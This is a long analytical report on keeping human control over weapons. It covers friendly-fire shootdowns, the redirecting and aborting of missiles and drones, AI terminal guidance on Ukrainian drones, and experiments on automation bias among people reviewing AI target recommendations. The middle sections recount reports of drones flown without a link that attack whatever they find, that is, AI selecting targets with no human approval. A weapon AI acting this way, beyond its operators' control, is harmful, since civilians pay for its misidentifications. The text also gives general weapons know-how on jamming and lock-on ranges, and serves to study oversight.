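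Attempts to stop the firing also failed. A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the battle watch gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes, and the crew ignored or did not hear other calls to stop. Both launches took place within about a minute, so the order came too late to prevent the second.

### What the crews knew

| Incident | What the crew believed | Evidence against it | Time |
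|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | An Iranian fighter was descending to attack | Aegis data showed the aircraft climbing | About 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile was coming at the battery | Little on the crew's own screens; other units had a wider picture | About 1 minute |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Cruise missiles were approaching | Several signs of friendly aircraft, and the plan for their return | Two launches within about a minute |

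In all three cases, a person decided to fire. The captain of the Vincennes had more than three times as long as the Patriot crew and still fired on the basis of false reports. More time helps if it brings new evidence or if somebody uses it to check the evidence already available. The Patriot crew would probably have received new evidence by waiting. On the two cruisers, somebody needed to check people's reports against the ship's own systems and plans, and then speak up.

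### When a short window justifies automatic fire

The usual argument for automatic fire is that a rule requiring human approval is worthless if nobody can approve in time. The argument is strong for missiles over open sea. One person facing four missiles at 1,000 m/s has less than two seconds for each. The missiles carry no people, and if the computer fires at a false radar echo, the likely result is a wasted interceptor that falls into the water. Patriot's record over land also supports the argument. In 2003, operating largely automatically, it succeeded in eight of nine engagements against ballistic missiles and probably in the ninth.

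The argument weakens when the object on the screen could be an aircraft with people in it. Let *p* be the chance that it is a real threat, *M* the number of deaths if the crew let a real threat through, and *F* the number if they shoot down something harmless. Firing leads to fewer deaths on average if *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*), assuming that the interceptor works. Slides from a course on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) suggest that a missed ballistic missile could kill thousands, and that shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. If *M* is 1,000 and *F* is 2, firing leads to fewer deaths on average even if the chance of a real threat is only 0.2%.

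The same calculation gives a very different result for the Vincennes. The year before, missiles from an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, the Stark. Weighing 37 deaths against the 290 people on the airliner means the crew would have needed to be about 89% sure that the aircraft was hostile before firing. This calculation is crude and leaves out the law's protection of civilians, but it shows why a rule that suits ballistic missiles can be reckless in airspace that airliners share.

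The objects that leave the least time for approval also tend to be the easiest to identify. Hardly any crewed aircraft fly at 1,000 m/s just above the sea, so an object that leaves a crew 7 seconds is usually easy to recognise as a missile. Objects that could be a returning jet or an airliner fly at 300 m/s or less, and a crew that detects one at 25 km has nearly a minute. A commander could therefore order automatic fire only for fast, low objects from a sector with no friendly flights, and require approval for everything else. The order could also expire before friendly aircraft are due back.

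Such an order has two weak points. The first is that it relies on the computer measuring the target correctly, and Patriot classified an F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Requiring two separate sensors to agree would reduce that risk but take more time. The second, a large attack by slower missiles, is harder to deal with, since four of them already cut the minute to 15 seconds each. The Defense Science Board proposed repairing the identification equipment, setting safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control over what the battery does. These measures help here because they prepare the decision before the attack. A crew that knows which corridor the jets will use can quickly rule out many mistakes.

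Human approval will not prevent every such mistake. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that another American aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* names at least one Kuwaiti fighter as the suspected cause of three American losses that March. If pilots fired in these cases, as they probably did, having a person in the loop did not prevent the losses.

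The argument that human approval takes too long hardly applies to the sentry gun. The SGR-A1 can detect people at up to about 2 km at night. Suppose it must stop an intruder at least 200 metres away. Someone detected at 2 km would take 20 minutes to reach that point walking at 1.5 m/s, or five minutes sprinting at 6 m/s. Trees and hills would shorten these times by delaying detection, but usually not to a few seconds. An operator could use that time to look through the camera, speak to the person and call an officer before deciding whether to fire.

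## Recall, redirection and limits after launch

People can sometimes stop or divert a weapon after firing it if they have a working link to it and learn something that changes their minds. An air defence interceptor reaches its target within seconds, which leaves little time to reconsider. A cruise missile can fly for more than an hour, long enough for a crowd to gather at the target.

### Changing an attack in flight

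The Tomahawk cruise missile gives people the most time to intervene after launch. It flies a little below the speed of sound and can hit a target 1,000 miles (1,600 km) away, a trip of nearly two hours. NAVAIR's *Tomahawk*, a US Navy web page, describes the two-way satellite link the missile has had since its 2004 version. Controllers can use it to switch the missile to any of 15 alternate targets stored before launch, or to send it to new GPS coordinates. The missile can also circle over an area while they decide. In a test described in Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting*, a missile launched from a destroyer took a picture with its camera, sent it to a fleet headquarters and circled while waiting for instructions.

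*Modern, mature, powerful*, a page by the manufacturer RTX, says the missile can change course "instantly on command". The people giving the command need longer, because somebody has to learn that the target has changed, work out which missile is heading for it, and reach an officer with the authority to divert it. Tomahawks hit the school in Minab, and even a perfect link to the missiles could have saved it only if somebody had recognised the building as a school while they were in the air.

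Operators of the Switchblade, an American loitering munition, work on a shorter timescale. The small Switchblade 300 can fly for about 20 minutes while its operator searches for a target through its camera. Once the operator designates a target, the munition dives. A company statement in ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020) describes a "wave-off" feature that lets the operator cancel the attack within seconds of impact and attack again later. According to Seapower, the feature is meant for when the operator spots non-combatants too close to the target.

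A munition can still be far from its target when the last chance to cancel comes "within seconds" of impact. The larger Switchblade 600 sprints at 185 km/h, or about 51 metres a second, according to AeroVironment's *Switchblade® 600 Block 2*. If the last chance came three seconds before impact (an invented figure), the munition would be about 150 metres from the target. The operator could not cancel the strike if a cyclist came round the corner after that.

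A Switchblade cannot land for reuse. According to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, it can self-destruct in the air if no target turns up before the battery runs low. This removes the temptation to pick a poor target just to avoid wasting the munition, although debris still falls to the ground.

First-person-view (FPV) drones are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers while wearing goggles that show the drone's camera view. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based partly on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and companies, lists signal delays of two to three seconds among the pilots' difficulties. A truck travelling at 60 km/h covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot may be steering towards a place the truck has already left. The pilot may also order the drone to turn away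 after it has already hit.

The table compares these forms of intervention. The delays for the satellite link and for self-destruction are estimates.

| Action | Link needed | Delay | Last chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect a cruise missile | Two-way satellite link | About a second for the signal, minutes or more for people to decide | When the missile is too close to turn away |
| Steer an FPV drone | Radio or fibre-optic cable | Up to 2–3 seconds by radio, almost none by cable | Just before impact, or earlier if jamming cuts the radio |
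| Wave off a loitering munition | Radio | The operator's reaction time and the signal | A few seconds before impact |
| Order self-destruction | Radio; a preset timer needs no link | The operator's reaction time and the signal | Shortly before impact, while the munition still has power |

### When the link fails

Designers and commanders have to decide beforehand what a weapon will do if it loses contact. It can abort by destroying itself or crashing somewhere harmless. This is the safest choice for people near the target, but it lets an enemy defeat attacks by jamming. A reusable drone can return to its crew if it can still navigate. Jamming often blocks satellite navigation as well, so the drone may have to steer by comparing the ground below with stored images. In a three-mile test flight by the Ukrainian company ZIR System, a drone used this method to return to its starting point without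 GPS.

A weapon can also continue to the target that a person approved, although that approval is based on how the target looked when the image feed was lost. Or it can search for something else to attack, in which case software selects the target instead of the person. A munition programmed to search this way becomes an autonomous weapon system in the US sense as soon as it selects its own target, even if a person closely controlled it for the first half of its flight.

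The best response to jamming can change during the flight. VGI-9, a guidance system widely used on Ukrainian FPV drones, has a "cruise control" mode that gets the drone through jamming before the pilot has chosen a target, without the drone having to attack anything by itself. According to CSIS, the pilot sees on the screen that the signal is weakening, levels the drone out and switches the mode on. The drone then holds its height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area, after which the pilot looks for a target.

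A commander could combine these rules by stage. A drone that loses its link before approval might fly home, while one that loses it after approval might continue for up to 30 seconds and then crash in an empty field.

### Last-stage guidance in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block drone signals within roughly 200–300 metres. A drone flying at an assumed 20 metres a second spends up to 15 seconds in that zone, which is when its pilot most needs to steer. Developers responded with last-stage guidance, in which the pilot picks the target before the drone enters the zone and software completes the attack.

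The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes Underdog, a small module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics. The pilot flies the drone close to the target area, where a window on the screen enlarges objects of interest. The pilot places a cursor on one and selects "pixel lock", and the software tracks that object and steers the drone into it. A similar module from another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, costs about $50 to $100. One algorithm follows the target while another flies the drone.

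A pilot may still be able to stop an attack after lock-on. At a demonstration, an Underdog drone repeatedly dived at a moving car, and each time the test pilot took back control just before impact. A VGI-9 pilot can also adjust the aim slightly during the dive, for instance towards the thinner armour of a tank. Both interventions need a working link, but pilots often lock on because the link is about to fail.

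In an attack near the Russian border, jammers had stopped two ordinary drones from hitting a warehouse where Ukrainian soldiers believed a Russian drone team was hiding. A pilot called Lipa tried again with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Lipa's navigator checked the picture against a map, they agreed on the building, and Lipa flicked a switch. The drone lost its signal on the way down and still hit the wall. After the signal was lost, Lipa and the navigator could not have stopped the drone if a civilian had walked out of the door.

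Lock-on range affects how long the pilot's decision has to remain valid. Early Underdog modules could complete an attack from 400 metres, and by summer 2025 the range had reached 2,000 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers the first distance in 20 seconds and the second in 100. The longer range keeps the drone useful against bigger jammers, but it also leaves much more time for the situation in front of a target building to change after the pilot's decision.

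By the end of 2025 NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules, although drones under full human control were still far more common. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that in 2026 the technology spread to fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones, which attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. Russia has comparable weapons. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the Tyuvik drone's developers say it strikes by itself after an operator has determined the target.

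#### How much the hit rate improves

The best-known figures come from the CSIS study, which reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but the study does not give the number of flights they are based on. It also describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, although the ranges are consistent with anything from 3.5 to 8 times.

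The size of the gain depends heavily on the pilot. Frontline operators told CSIS that most cheap FPV missions succeed only 10–15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. A rate of 70–80% is 1.4 to 2.7 times what those skilled pilots achieve. Even this comparison may overstate the software's benefit, because pilots can lock on only after a drone has reached the target area. A count of locked-on attacks would therefore leave out drones lost on the way, which the figures for ordinary missions may include.

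Later figures are inconclusive. DroneXL (2026) gives a direct-hit rate of over 70% for the Bumblebee, but that figure comes from a sales pamphlet. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that the first ten launches with The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module all hit, with the software guiding the last 400–500 metres. Ten launches is a small sample, and a module with a true hit rate of 75% would still hit with all ten about one time in eighteen.

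Some users are less enthusiastic. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine drones AI swarms*, a pilot with the call sign Bandera, whose unit had tested AI targeting, called it "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with a vehicle on uneven ground. Technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be less accurate than those under skilled human control. As of July 2026, Axe thinks the technology has since largely solved the jamming problem. These accounts can all be right, because an average pilot facing a jammer probably gains a lot from last-stage guidance, while an expert with a clear signal may gain nothing.

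A high hit rate also does not show whether the pilot chose the right target. Software that follows a locked vehicle perfectly will follow an ambulance just as well if the pilot mistook it for an army truck.

#### Keeping control through a cable

Some units have avoided jamming by flying drones that unspool a fibre-optic cable behind them. The cable carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these drones make up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about 20%. While the cable is intact, the pilot can watch the target and turn the drone away until the last moment.

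A cable can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range, so a drone hunting convoys 150 miles away cannot use one. But the National Guard's choice is strong evidence against the claim that jamming leaves no alternative to automation. At short range, commanders can often choose between a weapon that needs no pilot in the final part of its flight and one whose link to its pilot the enemy cannot jam.

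### Drones said to choose their own targets

Reports about Ukraine often don't distinguish between drones that finish an attack on their own and drones that choose their own target. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, cites reports of Ukrainian loitering munitions that strike "without human approval" at the end of their flight. That description would fit both Lipa's Bumblebee, whose crew had picked the building moments earlier, and a drone that nobody had given a particular target.

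The most specific claim of the second kind comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who told New Scientist in June 2026 about a test two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut in what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", with no link to their operators and no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said of such a drone, as quoted in AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

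Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) overstates the evidence when it says that the manufacturer "confirmed" the killings. According to AI Directory, the team sent piloted drones to the area afterwards, found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers and concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. Artillery or another unit's drones could also have killed them, since that part of the front was heavily contested. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the story, because he is the developer of a new autonomous system and wants Ukraine to relax its rules.

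Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and that a weapon without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. Without such records, the claim is hard to prove, and those responsible for an unlawful attack could easily deny it.

| Claim | Basis | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian software can search a set zone and attack what it recognises | Developers' accounts to CSIS and The New York Times | Fairly good for what the software can do, weak for how often anyone uses it |
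| Ten drones flew without a link in 2024 with orders to attack whatever they found | One manufacturer's account | Weak, though technically plausible |
| Those drones killed two soldiers | Bodies found later by piloted drones | Very weak |
| Some Russian drones can find, select and strike targets without an operator | A research report summarised by Kryzhanivska | Moderate for what the designs can do |

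ZIR's software is among those in the first row. Its operators can upload a mission to find and attack targets within a specified zone, and the software can carry it out without communications. The founder of another company, X-Drone, described training software to look for a stationary object such as an oil tank and hit it without a pilot. The Russian claim appears in Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, along with a report that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026. Autonomous guidance can mean only navigating without satellites, so the attack does not show that those drones chose what to hit.

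The earlier Small Wars Journal article describes official Ukrainian policy as prohibiting *fully autonomous targeting* in the final stage of an interception. This fits practice better than the second article's statement that Ukraine prohibits AI at that stage, which, taken literally, would ban the last-stage guidance its forces use every day. *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry was promoting AI that identifies targets in the last phase of flight. The earlier article's wording is still ambiguous, because software that "identifies" a target may be confirming one a person chose or selecting one itself.

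### Limits set before launch

If nobody can reach a weapon in flight, people can still restrict what it can do. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*. The ICRC wants states to make such limits binding. Foulkes (2026) reports in *Killer robots* that United Nations talks failed to achieve this in November 2026.

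An *area* limit confines the weapon to a place that people have studied, such as a stretch of open sea or a trench line. The limit depends on accurate navigation. A drone that has lost GPS and misjudges its position by a kilometre may search a village outside the area while calculating that it is still inside.

A limit on *target type* works best for objects that civilians do not use, such as tanks or air defence radars. It works badly for vans. ZIR's software can recognise infantry, tanks, civilian cars and minivans, but correctly recognising a minivan does not show whether soldiers or a family are inside. The limit also depends on accurate recognition, and both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and other decoys. A weapon that searches by type may attack a decoy wherever the enemy has put it, perhaps beside a house.

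A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage when other controls fail. In a hypothetical case where each attack has a 5% chance of hitting something civilian, ten attacks carry a 40% chance of at least one such mistake, and two attacks about 10%. This assumes the mistakes are unrelated, but ten drones with the same software may all misidentify the same type of bus. That is a reason to launch two and check the results before sending more.

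#### Why duration matters

A *time* limit restricts how far the situation can drift from what a person last saw. Suppose that civilians enter a target area at random, on average λ times an hour, and that *t* hours pass between the last human look and the strike. The chance that at least one entry occurs in between is

1 − e^(−λ*t*)

With an invented rate of 0.5 entries an hour, the chance of at least one entry is about 5% after 6 minutes and 63% after 2 hours. The table adds other times and a second column for the case where the planners underestimated the rate and civilians arrive three times an hour.

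| Time since the last human look | Roughly comparable to | 0.5 entries an hour | 3 entries an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | A wave-off at the last moment | 0.07% | 0.4% |
| 100 seconds | Lock-on from 2,000 metres, with no link afterwards | 1.4% | 8% |
| 6 minutes | A short search without a link | 5% | 26% |
| 20 minutes | A search lasting a Switchblade 300's full endurance | 15% | 63% |
| 2 hours | A long cruise missile flight that nobody reviews | 63% | 99.8% |

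Short time limits reduce the risk to civilians when a forecast is wrong. A commander who underestimates civilian traffic sixfold faces a 26% chance of civilians entering the area with a 6-minute limit, but with a 2-hour limit an entry is almost certain. Shrinking the area also reduces the risk, and if entries are proportional to its size, halving it helps as much as halving the time.

The formula simplifies a good deal. Civilians do not arrive evenly through the day, and the five minutes after a school lets out can be more dangerous than the hour before. A person who enters may leave before the strike or stay clear of the blast, so the figures are not the chance of killing someone. They also assume that the last look was accurate. If there is a 10% chance that it missed somebody already there, the total risk after 6 minutes is about 14% instead of 5%, and no time limit, however short, can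 bring it below 10%.

### Live control or preset limits

A radio link can put the operator in danger because an enemy who detects its signals can trace them, and armies hunt drone crews. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* describes a Ukrainian system that awards units 25 points for killing or wounding a Russian drone operator and 12 for killing an infantryman. The team in the warehouse that Lipa attacked was a drone crew. A commander who tells pilots to keep transmitting until impact, in case they need to abort, is asking them to accept more risk to protect others.

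Much of that risk is avoidable, because a pilot can sit some distance from the antenna and a cable gives off no radio signal to trace. Live control is also sometimes possible at long range. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that attacks oil refineries inside Russia, flies parts of its route by itself, but an operator told CSIS about controlling the final approach to a target more than 1,250 km away. Ukrainian officials declined to explain how the link works.

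Preset limits cannot be jammed and need no attention from the crew during the flight, but whoever sets them has to predict what the area will contain. That is reasonable for warships far from shipping lanes, where the prediction is simple and an error is unlikely to put many civilians at risk. It is much less reasonable in a town, where it would mean predicting when residents will return for their belongings or an ambulance will come for the wounded.

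A commander can use both the link and the limits in a single flight. The operator can keep the link for as long as it lasts, and the limits can take over when it fails, with time counted from the last clear picture rather than from launch. A drone that lost contact 10 seconds after its pilot checked the target could then finish the attack, while one that had been out of contact for half an hour would have to abort. Commanders would have to accept that jamming would defeat some attacks under this rule.

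The hardest case may be the middle-strike drone over a supply road. Its targets are moving trucks and vans, civilians use the same roads, and the drone is well beyond the range of cable control. A limit on target type would allow almost any vehicle, and a limit on area would cover miles of traffic. Unless a person sees the specific vehicle shortly before the drone locks on to it, the preset limits do little to distinguish military drivers from civilians.

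## How well people catch a machine's errors

Every check described so far works only if a person notices when the machine is wrong. Long before AI proposed targets, researchers studied how well people do this, mostly pilots, control-room operators and doctors. They found three problems: automation bias, loss of vigilance, and loss of situational understanding. All three let errors through, but a remedy for one may not help with another.

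### Three ways to miss an error

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example when software labels a crane lorry "missile launcher" and the analyst agrees even though the image clearly shows a crane. In an error of omission, a person overlooks something, such as a clinic beside the target, because the software did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, links the bias to people's preference for mental shortcuts. People overlook signs of an error or assume the system's judgment is better than their own.

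People can lose vigilance even if they don't particularly trust the machine. When errors are rare, careful checking almost never finds one, and attention drifts. If software gets one target in 200 wrong (an invented rate), a reviewer who checks 50 a day will see a mistake about once every four days. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

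Better software can therefore lead reviewers to catch a smaller share of its errors. If an upgrade cuts the errors from 10 to 5 in every 1,000 targets, but the share the reviewer catches falls from 60% to 20%, four errors still get through, the same number as before the upgrade.

People who only monitor a machine lose understanding of the situation. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people doing a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice by applying rules. When the program failed, people who understood the situation less well took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the lost understanding was that people had shifted from active to passive thinking, taking in the program's conclusions without working anything out themselves. How much understanding people lost depended heavily on how much control they kept over the task.

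An air defence supervisor with this problem may be alert and suspicious of the computer but still not know which aircraft are due back. An alarm, which would help a supervisor whose attention had drifted, would do little for one who lacks the information to take over.

### Experiments with aircraft identification

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest military-themed experiment, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, the person then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained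 or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the chance that they changed their answer was about 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI trust it too much, while people who know more have learned its limits.

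But changing an answer can be reasonable. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin, and someone who is almost guessing has good reason to take advice from a system that sounds well tested.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to identify the aircraft.

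| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted for age, sex, practice score and views of AI) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Even the last row understates the problem, because participants could switch to the wrong answer only if they had started with the right one, and many had not. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, discusses a stricter measure that counts only the right answers people abandon. If participants identified the aircraft as well in these rounds as they had in practice, civilians gave up roughly one right answer in three when the AI contradicted it, and cadets roughly one in nine.

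The cadets did better, but the experiment cannot show that their training was the reason. They took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar, and more of them had studied science or engineering. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for several of these differences and still found a gap, but they draw no conclusion about its cause.

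Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is probably too high. They describe the analysis as covering only rounds in which the person and the AI disagreed, yet its 516 cadet rounds are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which cadets already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

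The cadets changed their answers more often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The civilians' rates were almost the same in both cases. Telling reviewers about a system's test record may therefore help, provided the record is accurate and covers the conditions they are working in.

Cummings helped design the interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. The work used a "decision ladder", a model of the steps from noticing something to acting on it, to identify which steps the Navy should automate and which it should leave to people. A test of a simple mock-up decision aid showed a potential for automation bias. Operators have little time to redirect missiles, but it is uncertain how much time pressure adds to the bias. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, research on time pressure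 has produced conflicting results, and the effect may depend on the task.

### When a person improves on the machine

Despite automation bias, people also correct machines. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) so that they could compare different tasks. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

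The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, both with the same design and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
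|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that the better people are at a task, the better they judge when to overrule the AI. In 2024 the Pentagon's analysts identified objects correctly more often than Maven did, just as people outperformed the AI in the bird task. As recognition improves, the analysts may become less accurate than the software, like the people judging hotel reviews.

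If analysts can no longer improve on a label such as "missile launcher", that would be a reason to change what they check. They may still be better than the software at judging whether a charity uses the warehouse next door. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving the AI only the parts of a task at which it is clearly better. Only three of their experiments divided the work this way in advance, and the average gain (*g* = 0.22) was too uncertain to rule out chance.

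The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about current AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, notes that the 2022–23 studies, taken alone, showed no overall gain or loss. Accuracy scores also usually count all mistakes equally, whereas a commander may accept missing several launchers to avoid hitting one school bus.

Language models may make checking harder because they write fluently. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that fluent, persuasive text could worsen automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research on office-type work in which people who received fluent help felt they understood the material well but learned the least. The same could happen to an officer who reads only a summary of an intelligence file.

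### How far the results apply to soldiers

Many of the people in these experiments had little reason to be careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks and so rewards speed. Studies that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker automation bias or none.

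Civilian experiments may therefore exaggerate how readily a trained analyst would accept a bad target. But they also leave out conditions that could make an analyst more likely to accept one, such as a twelve-hour shift or a superior waiting for the list. The survey also suggests that automation bias is stronger when people make predictions, such as whether an offender will commit another crime, because the task is harder. Rating someone as a probable militant, as Lavender reportedly did, is closer to making such a prediction than to recognising a tail fin.

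The cadets are closer to the people who will use these systems, but they were students filling in a 12-minute survey for very little course credit. The survey could not measure errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with sergeants, experienced officers and other branches of the forces. Until those exist, the comparisons between groups are more useful than the percentages, and the 8.3% figure can't be taken as the rate at which officers accept wrong targets.

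### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

The obvious response to an unreliable reviewer is to add another. If each catches 60% of errors and they miss errors independently, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so together they catch 84%. But two reviewers who look at the same screen tend to miss the same things. If *q* is the share of errors that each one misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

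*q*² + *r* × *q*(1 − *q*)

A correlation of 0 means the misses are unrelated, and 1 means both reviewers always miss the same errors. The 60% and 40% in the table are invented. The last column shows what happens if each reviewer checks less carefully because somebody else is also checking.

| Correlation between misses | Caught if each reviewer catches 60% | Caught if each reviewer catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
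| 0 | 84% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 52% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |

When two relaxed reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the pair does worse than one careful reviewer. The correlation was probably high at Minab, where the reviewers apparently used the same outdated entry. A commander can lower it by giving the second reviewer different evidence or by hiding the first reviewer's answer.

A force could also use a language model as the second reviewer, since it does not get bored. But the model may give too much weight to the first system's output, especially if both read the same file. *Trusting the Tool* tests how far language models rely on another program's assurances when they look for security flaws in computer code.

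### The dispute over last-moment overrides

Michael Santoro, a management professor, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a last-moment human override is the least reliable safeguard against an algorithm's errors. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers who see one look for further clues in its movements, its timing and what is nearby. Santoro reasons that if those clues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition under stress.

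Santoro answers the common objection that combat is too varied for any model by arguing that a tired person with seconds to decide will probably also fail in a situation too new for the model. Any rule for firing on vans must also balance missed threats against civilian deaths, and Santoro wants senior people to set that balance beforehand so that it does not vary between operators. During the operation, people would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong rather than second-guess individual decisions.

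In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) defends human judgment using a case in which it failed. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. The platoon's snipers reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos approved fire, which hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers.

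Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but would not let a machine decide in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. In Ramos's view, soldiers interpret intent and context, while software only compares pixels with learned patterns. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

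The incident fits Santoro's argument better than Ramos's conclusion. An exhausted leader had consistent reports and still approved a mistake. The reports may also have been less independent than they seemed, because people who expect an approaching enemy are more likely to interpret movement as hostile. A machine would not necessarily have done better, since an autonomous weapon with the same reports might have fired sooner.

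Santoro's alternative also has a weakness, because watching a system for rare, system-wide failures is the kind of monitoring that dulls vigilance. Endsley and Kiris found that people with a poor understanding of the situation were slower to respond when automation failed. An operator who has not followed the individual decisions may also struggle to recognise when they are drifting. Software could detect some signs of this, such as a sudden rise in the number of vans among the targets, but a person would still have to work out the cause.

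Much of the disagreement depends on whether the person knows something the machine doesn't. Santoro's criticism applies to operators who have no more information than the system and almost no time, so their approval adds little. But a drone pilot who sees a bus pull up beside the target has new information, and a late override may be the only way to use it. Late decisions can also limit the damage from earlier mistakes, as when the crew of the Gettysburg targeted a third American jet but did not fire. There is a good case for setting the acceptable risks early, as Santoro proposes, while keeping a late check wherever the person has a separate view of the target.

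### Which remedies work

| Remedy | Main problem it addresses | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the evidence before the recommendation | Automation bias | Fairly good, mostly from civilians |
| Requiring a written reason | Automation bias | Indirect |
| Minimum review times | Haste | Weak |
| Training | All three, to some extent | Promising, but the cause is unproven |
| Planting known false targets | Loss of vigilance | Indirect |
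| Tracking how often reviewers refuse | None directly; it may reveal a careless reviewer | Weak without another measure |

Showing reviewers the evidence before the AI's answer has the best support. In experiments that *Trusting the Tool* cites, people relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide before seeing the AI's answer. That supports having an analyst judge an unlabelled image before seeing the software's label. This also keeps the analyst working on the problem, which should help them understand the situation. Reviewers still need to justify any change of mind, because some people in the aircraft experiments gave a first answer and then abandoned it.

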